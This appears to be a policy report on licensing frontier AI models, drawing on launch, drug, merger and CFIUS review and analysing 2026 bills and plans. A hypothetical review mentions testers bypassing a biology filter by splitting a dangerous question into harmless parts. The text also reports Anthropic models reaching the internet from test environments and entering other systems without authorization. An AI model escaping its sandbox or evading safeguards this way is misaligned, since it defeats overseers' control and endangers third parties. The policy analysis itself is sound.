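If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own copy, ask hosting sites to do the same, warn users and release a safer version. Some users would comply, particularly cloud companies with contracts and reputations to protect. This would help with the largest models, which need expensive hardware that few people own. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, and people planning to misuse the model would have the least reason to delete their copies.

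Suspending a license would protect the public from a hosted model, but if the weights had been published, it would mostly punish the developer. Publishing weights should therefore need a separate approval, and reviewers should assume that users will remove the safeguards and add new tools. A developer could first host the model for several months and give reviewers a record of how people misused it, although that record cannot rule out abilities that someone might later add with further training.

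A review should also consider the benefits of open weights. Researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. Both can continue their work if the developer or the government shuts down the hosted version. For a model with no dangerous abilities, these benefits may easily outweigh the loss of control. The case for stricter review applies to models whose abilities would be dangerous without safeguards.

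### How launch insurance works

An operator must be able to pay the "maximum probable loss", usually through insurance. This amount is based on the worst accident that the FAA considers likely enough to count, rather than on an average like expected casualties. The FAA's insurance rules set the cutoff at a probability of 1 in 10 million for harm to outsiders and 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property.

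Suppose the worst accident above the cutoff would injure ten outsiders. At $5 million per person, a figure the FAA and its industry advisers favored in 2021, the injuries would come to $50 million. The FAA would then add an amount for property damage.

Congress capped the required coverage at $500 million for claims by outsiders and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if the world market does not offer that much at a reasonable price. If outsiders win claims above the required insurance, the federal government may pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, but only if Congress first provides the money. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) estimated this ceiling at $3.1 billion in 2017. Whoever is legally liable is responsible for anything above the ceiling.

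Congress created this arrangement in 1988, partly because two treaties make a country liable for damage its launches cause to other countries. The government would therefore owe money for some accidents even without the insurance law. Requiring companies to carry insurance reduces what taxpayers might have to pay.

The companies involved in a launch also waive claims against one another. If a rocket destroys the satellite it is carrying, the satellite's owner cannot sue the launch company for the loss. This prevents expensive lawsuits and means each company has to insure only its own property. People outside the launch keep their right to sue.

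Even with decades of data on rockets, the FAA's calculation of how much insurance launch operators need has weaknesses. GAO found that the FAA had revised its method without checking whether the probability cutoffs still divided the risk fairly between companies and taxpayers. The agency was also using an outdated cost per casualty, which could leave operators with too little insurance.

### Whether anyone could calculate the figure for AI

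An insurer could probably estimate some losses from an AI model, such as the cost of a data leak or of faulty advice to a business, because these resemble risks that companies already insure. The insurer does not need to know the worst possible outcome if the policy caps its total payment at, for example, $50 million.

A maximum probable loss is much harder to calculate, because someone has to decide which disasters are likely enough to include. If the chance that a particular model helps cause an epidemic could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the required insurance could be close to zero or beyond what any insurer could pay.

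AI can also cause losses for many companies at the same time. Insurers usually rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year. A rocket accident can be terrible, but it happens in a limited area. But if thousands of companies use one AI model and attackers find a flaw in it, all of them could make claims at once.

Mutual waivers would also be harder to apply to AI. A satellite owner knows the risks of a launch and can buy insurance, while an AI service may have millions of customers who do not know the risks and cannot insure against them. Waivers might suit contracts between a developer and a large cloud company, but extending them to ordinary users would deny compensation to some of the people most likely to be harmed.

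Congress could avoid the calculation by choosing a fixed amount, as US nuclear law does. Owners of large reactors must buy a set amount of insurance and share any costs above that amount from an accident at any reactor. A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But it could also make careful developers pay for a careless developer's accident, and a small company might be unable to contribute.

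### What the federal subsidy does to incentives

Launch companies pay nothing for the government's promise to cover large claims, so the promise is a subsidy. It can also make some safety measures less worthwhile to the companies. Suppose a flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $2.5 billion in damage, and the operator has $500 million of insurance. The average loss is $250,000 per flight, of which the company would pay $50,000 through a fair insurance premium and the government would bear $200,000. Society would benefit from a $100,000 safety measure that removed the danger, but the company would lose money by buying it because it would save only the $50,000 premium.

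The subsidy weakens incentives most for a wealthy company that could have paid the $2.5 billion itself. It makes less difference to the incentives of a small company, which would go bankrupt long before it paid that much. In that case, the subsidy mainly helps the victims, who might otherwise receive nothing.

In launch licensing, the safety review reduces this problem because the operator must meet the FAA's risk limits whether or not the extra safety saves it money. A similar subsidy for AI would be more dangerous, because regulators have no comparable limits and rare disasters may account for most of the expected harm. The largest developers can also pay for a good deal of damage themselves. If Congress wanted to guarantee compensation for victims, it could charge developers for the coverage and keep the right to recover the compensation from any developer that broke its license conditions.

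## Who should approve AI models: proposals, objections and legal limits

Suspending a license, ordering an investigation and requiring insurance all depend on an official with legal power over the developer. No US official has a general power of this kind over AI models. Since June 2026, AI companies, think tanks and members of Congress have published competing plans to create that power. The plans differ on who would examine a model, what the examiner would look for and whether anyone could stop its release.

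### Plans that let the government refuse

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. It compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. Amodei proposed a regime modeled on the FAA, in which any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

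The tests could be run by a government agency or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Either way, the government could block or reverse a release that posed "unacceptable risks" in one of the four areas. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favoritism, strong security for model weights and prompt reports of safety incidents. His essay does not define an unacceptable risk or name the agency that would decide, and reviewers would probably argue most about the definition.

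Amodei had aircraft certification in mind, which differs from launch licensing. The FAA approves an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers, and it lets authorized employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. This arrangement spares the agency from hiring thousands of engineers, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later faulted both Boeing and the FAA's oversight of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Any plan that relies on outside examiners for AI has to explain who will oversee them.

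*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes a broader test. It would require a review of every frontier model before its release in the United States, and the only question would be whether the model is safe to release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get each model first. Officials could block a model for a limited time and could reverse that decision.

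Under Sexton's plan, a developer could not release a model that failed review. This is a veto, although Sexton wrote that he did not want to give the government a standing veto, which in his view it already has. His objection is to a veto that depends on a company's relationship with the White House. He suggested that either CAISI or licensed private auditors review the models. CAISI already tests models and could use classified evidence fairly easily, but Sexton put its budget at $15 million and thought it needed at least $100 million a year.

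Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal for AI regulation on drug regulation. A drug company must clear its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and needs the agency's approval before selling it. Salvador would similarly require a regulator's approval before a very large training run and again before release, with monitoring afterward. The scheme would cover only the largest projects. Salvador conceded that it would be hard to specify when a model is ready for release and to run experiments reliable enough to show it.

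### Plans that rely on private examiners

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use private auditors called independent verification organizations. The government would license these auditors, and AI developers would pay them. Under the July version, as Sexton describes it, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even while the developer was still building it.

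Sexton pointed out a large gap in this design, which is that nobody inside or outside government would have to decide before release whether to block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer could release a model unless an auditor raised an alarm and the Secretary acted on it, whereas a rocket that needs a launch license cannot fly until an official approves it.

Another weakness is that auditors who depend on a few AI companies for their income have a reason not to anger them. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. A government could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors to developers, or by collecting the fees itself and paying the auditors.

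Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would bring in private auditors more slowly. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no independent market for such audits exists yet. The government would therefore do the audits itself at first and gradually hand them over if good private firms emerged. It would approve every auditor, set the safety standards and keep the power to act when an auditor failed. This sequence resembles the early history of launch safety, when the FAA relied on the experts at military and NASA ranges, although those ranges were public bodies with no customers to please.

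OpenAI's June 2026 framework includes outside evaluation, but the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute also found that policymakers would still have to create most of what the plan needs, including the organizations to do the assessments.

Two other ideas are based on industries that partly regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body funded by the AI industry. The Treasury Department has reportedly considered a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC already supervises a private regulator of stockbrokers, which charges its members fees and can fine or expel them. Industry money could pay for experts whom CAISI cannot afford. But AI has only a few leading companies, so each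 would have far more influence over its regulator than a typical stockbroker has.

| Plan | Who examines the model | Who could stop it | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style regime | A government agency or authorized private bodies | The government, for four listed dangers | One decision-maker, not named |
| Third Way's vetting | CAISI or licensed auditors | CAISI, or the auditors if Congress let them | One lead body, which consults intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and others |
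| *Certified Safe* | A regulator, using required experiments | The regulator, before training and before release | One |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licensed auditors | The Secretary of Commerce | One, with private help |
| OpenAI's framework | An outside evaluator | Not the evaluator | Mainly one evaluating body |

Hassabis and the Treasury would also each give the main job to one body. Third Way's plan comes closest to the layered review used for launches, because several agencies would contribute knowledge that the lead body lacks. But Sexton did not say what would happen if the intelligence agencies and the lead body disagreed. Most of the plans focus on who should hold the veto and give little detail on how specialists in hacking and biology would reach a single decision.

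### The bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which took a fairly light approach to regulation. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

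*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, would weigh a model's benefits against its risks, unlike the launch safety limits. It defines acceptable risk mitigation partly by a model's "anticipated benefits". Counting benefits could prevent a regulator from refusing useful models over small risks, but the developer would usually know the most about those benefits and have the strongest reason to exaggerate them.

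In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). Developers would have to register each model and give the NSA its weights at least 21 days before release (PolicyRisk, 2026, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). The bill would also involve a second agency through a separate risk board based at NIST. A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

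That minimum fine equals the maximum in the 1984 launch law, but it would total only $36.5 million over a year, which a leading developer could treat as a cost of doing business. As PolicyRisk describes it, the bill mainly creates a duty to give the government access, which is weaker than a license that an official can refuse.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models and a "duty of care", a general legal obligation to avoid causing harm. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). ARI and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones (ARI, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than the negotiators and proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence"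 and a Cabinet-level AI department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

None of these proposals advanced before the November election. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because the Senate never voted on the bill, the outcome doesn't show how much support it had. In October, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published six principles for future legislation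 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

Three stronger bills appeared in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable political shift.

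Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act would create a full license, with approval required before every release of an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. All three could reproduce the FAA space office's conflict between promotion and protection, because Commerce also promotes industry. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

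### What developers must do without a license

On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

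*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

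Unlike the layers of a launch review, these layers all report to the company. An auditor might discover a serious danger, but the accord gives no official the power to stop the release. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

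On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, but that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed on the standards they should apply.

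State laws are binding but require less than a license would. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which Amodei describes as transparency laws. California's requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law allows 72 hours. A state can punish a developer that hides its safety practices or breaks its published promises, but these laws do not require developers to wait for approval. ARI considers this the main gap, since no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risk.

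The European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving regulators the power to block a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. An order to restrict or withdraw a model, like a suspended license, would do little once the developer had published the weights.

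### Incumbents and political favorites

Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects the companies that already lead. Each developer must pay for tests, lawyers and security before it earns anything from a model, and a large company can spread those costs over far more customers. When Amodei published his plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

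The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the policy is good. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, used a mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (2004) to show that established companies can get faster approvals even from a regulator that has no wish to favor them. The regulator knows more about them and risks less embarrassment by approving their products. An AI agency that had already reviewed ten models from OpenAI would probably trust the eleventh sooner than the first model from a start-up.

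Supporters reply that only the largest models would need a license, so most small companies would never apply. That is a good answer for now, but a fixed threshold of computing power would cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Congress could update the threshold and pay for a small developer's first review. Companies that publish their models' weights would be harder to protect, because agencies conducting a strict review might reject a dangerous open model while approving a hosted one with the same abilities.

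Established companies do not support every form of review. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audits and data sharing in the draft Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets. Confidentiality rules can reduce this risk. Launch companies, for example, already show the FAA technical designs that they keep from competitors.

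Political favoritism is a more serious danger. Sexton asked whether officials would have treated OpenAI the way they treated Anthropic in June 2026 if someone had reported a similar jailbreak. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Licensing could make favoritism worse, because a president hostile to a company could use a legal power to refuse approval instead of an informal request.

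In response, Amodei proposes limiting refusals to four listed dangers. This would help, but an official could still exaggerate one of the four. Licensed auditors would make the process somewhat more independent of the White House, although the Secretary of Commerce would still decide under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. An independent commission offers less protection than it once did, because the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. The best safeguard is probably a written record of the test results and the reasons for each decision, which a court could use to compare how the agency had treated two similar models.

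### Errors in both directions

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous product or by keeping a good one off the market. Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows how much the agency's behavior depends on protecting its reputation. Families and Congress can blame the agency when an approved drug kills people, but usually nobody can identify the people a delayed drug would have saved. An AI regulator would face the same pressure toward caution, although leading developers could complain about a delay much more loudly than unknown patients can.

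Whether a review justifies delaying a model depends partly on how likely the model is to cause serious harm. Suppose a model would bring society $50 million in benefits each week, and a four-week review would catch half of all serious dangers. The delay would cost $200 million. If the model had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the review would prevent an average of $50 million in harm, which is less than the delay would cost. If the chance were 10 percent, the review would prevent an average of $500 million in harm and be worthwhile. The agency would not know these numbers, but a short early test could help it decide which models need the longer review.

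Deadlines limit delay but can lead regulators to approve products too soon. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding is still a reason not to approve an AI model automatically when a review deadline passes.

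In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that drug regulation would transfer easily to frontier models. The regulated product is hard to define when users can add tools to a model or retrain it, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some possible harms. People can also copy a dangerous model or technique, whereas a drug does not spread from one patient to another. These are good arguments against copying the FDA's procedures and for a license that is easier to revise, but they are weaker arguments against any power to refuse a license.

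Amodei could be accused of inconsistency because he wants regulators to examine AI models before release, yet he complained that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He reasoned that AI will make many drugs safer and more predictable, while the risks of AI itself are arriving quickly. He would still have to show that an AI regulator could avoid the delays he dislikes in drug regulation.

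### Models abroad and inside companies

Opponents also warn that licensing would drive AI development to other countries. Under Third Way's proposal, however, the license would apply to everyone who offered a frontier model in the United States, so a developer that moved abroad would still need one unless it gave up its American customers. Large American data centers and investors would also be hard to replace.

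Foreign models with published weights are a bigger problem, because an American agency can forbid a cloud company to host an unlicensed Chinese model but cannot stop people from downloading it. If American developers had to wait three months while a comparable foreign model was already available, they would lose sales and the danger would remain. Reviewers should therefore assess how much a model adds to what people can already get, and officials should be able to shorten the review when it adds very little.

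A license that applies only at release would also not cover incidents during a company's internal use and testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Mascellino reported four similar cases, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization.

Several plans are meant to cover this earlier stage. Salvador would require approval before training, the FRONTIER Act as introduced allows emergency orders during development, and ARI and its allies want more examination before companies deploy models "both internally and externally". Requiring approval for every internal experiment would slow research and give the regulator more applications than it could handle. It would be more practical to license wide internal use, such as giving thousands of AI agents access to a company's main computer systems, and to require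 prompt reports of incidents in smaller experiments.

### What existing law allows

The export controls of June 2026 rested on a real but narrow legal power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, but gives it no general power over what American companies sell to Americans. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but a developer that could would have been able to keep its domestic customers. Export rules also generally do not cover software that its owner has already made freely available to the public, which limits their use against open weights.

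Other laws help in limited ways. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to demand reports about large training runs, but the power to collect information does not let the government refuse a release. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives or unfairly harms consumers, usually after the harm has begun. Federal agencies can also refuse to buy a model, which puts the most pressure on companies that want government contracts.

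A president cannot combine these powers into a permanent license by executive order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during the Korean War. A court would probably be just as skeptical of a president who required permission for every frontier model, and under the major questions doctrine, vague statutory wording would be a poor basis for that requirement. Developers and reviewers would also need rules that last beyond one presidency, and an executive order is easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

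The launch statute avoids these problems because Congress explicitly gave the Secretary of Transportation the power to refuse a license. Congress also gave refused applicants the right to a hearing and judicial review.

The same statute says that a launch is not an export, which settled how licensing relates to export controls. A law on AI licensing should likewise say when export controls still apply to a licensed model. Otherwise, one office could license a model and another could order the developer to shut it down.

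Congress could not simply hand the final decision to a private auditor either. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred the private regulator of stockbrokers from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would probably win its claim that a private body cannot use so much government power without supervision. ARI's condition that the government make the final decision is therefore useful for legal as well as practical reasons. The government would have to hear any appeal before a refusal did lasting damage.

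### Free speech

A developer might argue that a license requirement violates the First Amendment because it forces developers to get government permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export controls on encryption software, and a federal appeals court held that computer source code can be protected speech. But in 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed.

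Model weights seem closer to the DVD program, since people cannot read ideas in billions of numbers. The text a model produces looks much more like speech, but judges have not settled whose speech it is. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

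Whether a license survives a court challenge would depend heavily on its scope. A court would be more likely to accept a rule about whether a model can break into computer networks, because the rule targets a dangerous function. A rule against models that spread disinformation would require officials to judge ideas, and a court might well strike it down. Disinformation is not among Amodei's four dangers. Developers who publish model weights would have the strongest free speech claim, because they are publishing something that researchers want to study.

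Procedure would also matter if a court treated the license as a limit on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films because it did not ensure a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The Court also required the censor, rather than the distributor, to justify a ban. An AI license that allowed unlimited talks before the official deadline, as launch licensing does, would be hard to defend under those rules.

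Courts give Congress some room when national security is involved. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, accepting Congress's concern that Americans' data could reach a foreign adversary. That case involved foreign ownership, so it offers only partial support for restricting an American company's model.

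### Reasons and appeals

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, normally requires an agency to briefly explain why it refused an application. A court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's power. Before suspending a license, the agency must usually give the holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from these rules, so Anthropic had fewer ways to challenge the June order than an ordinary license holder would have.

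Secret evidence makes a licensing decision harder to appeal. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret. Ralls already owned the projects, though, so a developer applying for its first license might not have the same constitutional protection. Congress should therefore give applicants that right in the licensing law. A judge could read the classified test results privately.

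Court review may be too slow for AI, even when it is expedited. Congress sent challenges to the TikTok law straight to an appeals court to save time, and the court still took about seven months to decide. A frontier model could be two generations old by then. A developer refused approval would also need an appeal within the agency, decided within days by officials who took no part in the original decision. For a hosted model, those officials could allow limited access during the appeal.

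## A layered AI review worked through from filing to decision

A court may need months to hear an appeal, so agencies that license AI have to make most of their decisions quickly and get them right the first time. The example below shows how several agencies might do that. The company, the model, the dates and the time limits are imaginary. No bill in Congress contains this exact scheme, but many of its rules come from reviews the US government already runs.

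### The threshold, the file and the reviewers

Suppose Congress has created a licensing office as the lead agency. A developer must apply before releasing a general-purpose model if the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train or scores as well as any licensed model on a published set of tests. The second condition covers high-scoring models trained just under the computing limit. The government can still keep its own tests of dangerous abilities secret, because developers do not need them to know whether they must apply.

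The developer submits one file, which identifies the exact version of the model, its filters and its instructions. The office sends the file to every reviewer, passes their questions to the developer, and assigns each subject to only one reviewer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) already divide merger reviews this way. Both read every filing, but only one investigates a given deal, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

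Congress should specify in the law what the file must contain. The FTC and DOJ began using a longer merger form in February 2025 to help them spot problems sooner, and a federal court threw it out a year later. The agencies' appeal is still pending.

Three reviewers start work on the same day, and each can object on only one ground.

| Reviewer | Ground for objecting | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A thief could probably copy the model's weights | 21 days |
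| NSA | The model, with its safeguards, would significantly help people carry out serious cyberattacks | 30 days |
| Department of Health and Human Services | The model, with its safeguards, would significantly help people make a biological weapon | 60 days |

A real system would probably need more reviewers, such as ones for chemical weapons and loss of human control. The licensing office can also raise a serious danger that no reviewer covers.

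A reviewer that objects must state the ground for its objection and cite its evidence in writing. Similarly, under *Executive Order 12981* (1995), a department that wants the Commerce Department to deny an export license must give reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them.

### One model's path through the review

An imaginary company, Northfield, wants to offer a model called Tern through its own servers. An early test shows that Tern is good enough at hacking and biology to need a full review.

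| Date in 2027 | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Northfield files its application | 0 |
| March 8 | The office accepts the file and all three reviews begin | 7 |
| March 29 | CAISI finishes; the other reviewers list any changes they expect to demand | 28 |
| April 7 | The NSA finishes | 37 |
| May 7 | The health department finishes | 67 |
| May 14 | The office issues its decision | 74 |

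On March 29, the health department reports that its testers got past Tern's biology filter by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Northfield strengthens the filter by April 5 without retraining the model. The NSA can therefore keep its results on Tern's hacking ability and check only that the change has not weakened the other filters.

The early list of problems matters because all the reviewers are testing the same weights. Suppose Northfield had to spend ten days retraining Tern, and both ability reviews then started again. With the early list, the decision would come on June 14, after 105 days. If the health department reported the problem only at its deadline on May 7, the decision would come on July 23, after 144 days.

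On May 14, the office licenses Tern for hosted use only. Northfield must keep the filters on and report serious jailbreaks within 72 hours. The office publishes a dated decision that summarizes each reviewer's finding and explains the office's reasons, but leaves out details that would help an attacker.

The license also protects Northfield if the government suddenly changes its mind. This protection is modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine departments and White House offices that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the deal has a "safe harbor": the government can reopen the case only in limited circumstances, such as when it discovers that a company gave false information. An AI license would need a further exception for new evidence of serious danger, because users may discover abilities that the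 reviewers missed.

If the office had refused the license, Northfield could have appealed within five days to officials who took no part in the decision. Those officials would have had ten days to rule and could have allowed limited access in the meantime.

Small changes go through a faster review. In June, Northfield gives Tern a little extra training, repeats the main tests and finds that the scores are still within its license limits. It sends the results to the office and can release the update after five business days unless the office objects. Urgent repairs to safeguards can go out immediately.

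A developer could abuse the fast route by splitting a large change into several small ones. If the license allows a test score to rise by five points, three updates of two points each would raise it by six, even though no single update exceeds the limit. The office should therefore compare each update with the version the reviewers tested, rather than with the previous update.

### Running the reviews together

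If the three reviews ran one after another, they would take 21 + 30 + 60 = 111 days. Running them at the same time takes 60 days, the length of the longest review, and saves Northfield 51 days.

The longest review then determines when the decision comes. If CAISI cut its review from 21 days to 7, Northfield would not get its decision any sooner, because it would still be waiting for the health department. If the health department cut its review from 60 days to 40, Northfield would get its decision 20 days sooner. The office should therefore put extra experts on the longest review, even if another agency complains more about its workload.

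Seventy-four days is still uncomfortably long when leading developers replace their models every two or three months. If biologists did some of the work before Northfield filed and then needed only 30 days with the final version, the decision would come on day 44, but the office would also have to publish the time spent on the early work.

Running reviews in parallel also wastes some effort. If CAISI finds on day 21 that Northfield's security is far too weak to qualify, the other reviewers have already spent three weeks on a model that cannot get a license. That waste is acceptable if most applicants eventually succeed, but if most fail the security review, the office should do that review first.

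The time saved also depends on each reviewer having its own staff. Few people can test whether a frontier model's safeguards hold up under attack, and the NSA and the health department might both borrow the same team from CAISI. If that team had to finish one review before starting the other, the reviews would take 90 days instead of 60.

### The chance that every agency is on time

If each agency meets its deadline 90 percent of the time and their delays are independent, three agencies will all finish on time about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and five agencies about 59 percent. For the whole review to finish on time 90 percent of the time, each of three agencies would have to meet its deadline about 96.5 percent of the time, and each of five about 98 percent.

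However, delays often have a common cause. All three agencies would finish on time in 90 percent of cases if they were always late on the same applications, but in only 70 percent if each delayed a different tenth of them. For five agencies, the range is 50 to 90 percent.

A shared cause of delay can therefore make the overall record look better while making the bad cases worse, because it stops every review at once. CFIUS had this problem during recent gaps in government funding, which paused its legal deadlines for more than 120 days in total, according to its 2025 annual report. The longest pause ran from February 14 to April 30, 2026. Only parts of the Department of Homeland Security lacked funding during that period, but CFIUS paused the deadlines for every case. An AI office could reduce this risk by paying its reviewers from application fees that remain available when the annual budget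 runs out.

Sharing staff creates a different problem because it usually makes each agency less punctual. If competition for the same testers cut each agency's chance of being on time from 90 to 80 percent, three agencies with independent delays would all meet their deadlines only 51 percent of the time. Even if their delays always coincided, that figure would be at most 80 percent.

### Three rules for a missed deadline

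Since some agency will eventually be late, the law has to specify what happens next.

| Rule | What happens after the deadline | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continued waiting | The applicant waits until the agency decides | The agency has little reason to hurry |
| Automatic approval | The applicant can go ahead | Something dangerous goes out because reviewers were busy |
| Escalation | A named senior official takes over the decision | The official may know less, or may have political motives |

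Launch licensing relies on continued waiting. The other two rules need a closer look, and merger notification and CFIUS provide good tests of them.

Automatic approval also has a weaker form, in which an agency that doesn't respond in time loses its chance to object, but someone else still decides. In export licensing, a department that sends no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, and Commerce then decides. Senator Ted Cruz proposed something similar for AI in a 2025 bill that would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) gives each agency 90 days and one possible 30-day extension, after which the White House science office presumes that the agency does not object. Treating silence as no objection works well for an agency with only a minor interest, but it would be reckless for the only agency that understands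 biological weapons.

### How automatic approval works for mergers

Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and DOJ and then wait, usually for 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies can complete the deal. If either agency wants to look more closely, it sends a "second request" for documents before the 30 days end. Once both companies have substantially complied, the agency normally has another 30 days. To block the deal after that, it has to go to court.

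The system handled 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025. The agencies issued second requests in 41 of them, or about 2 percent of the deals in which they could. Automatic approval works for mergers mainly because the great majority are harmless, officials can pause the waiting period for the few that worry them, and the government can still sue after a deal closes.

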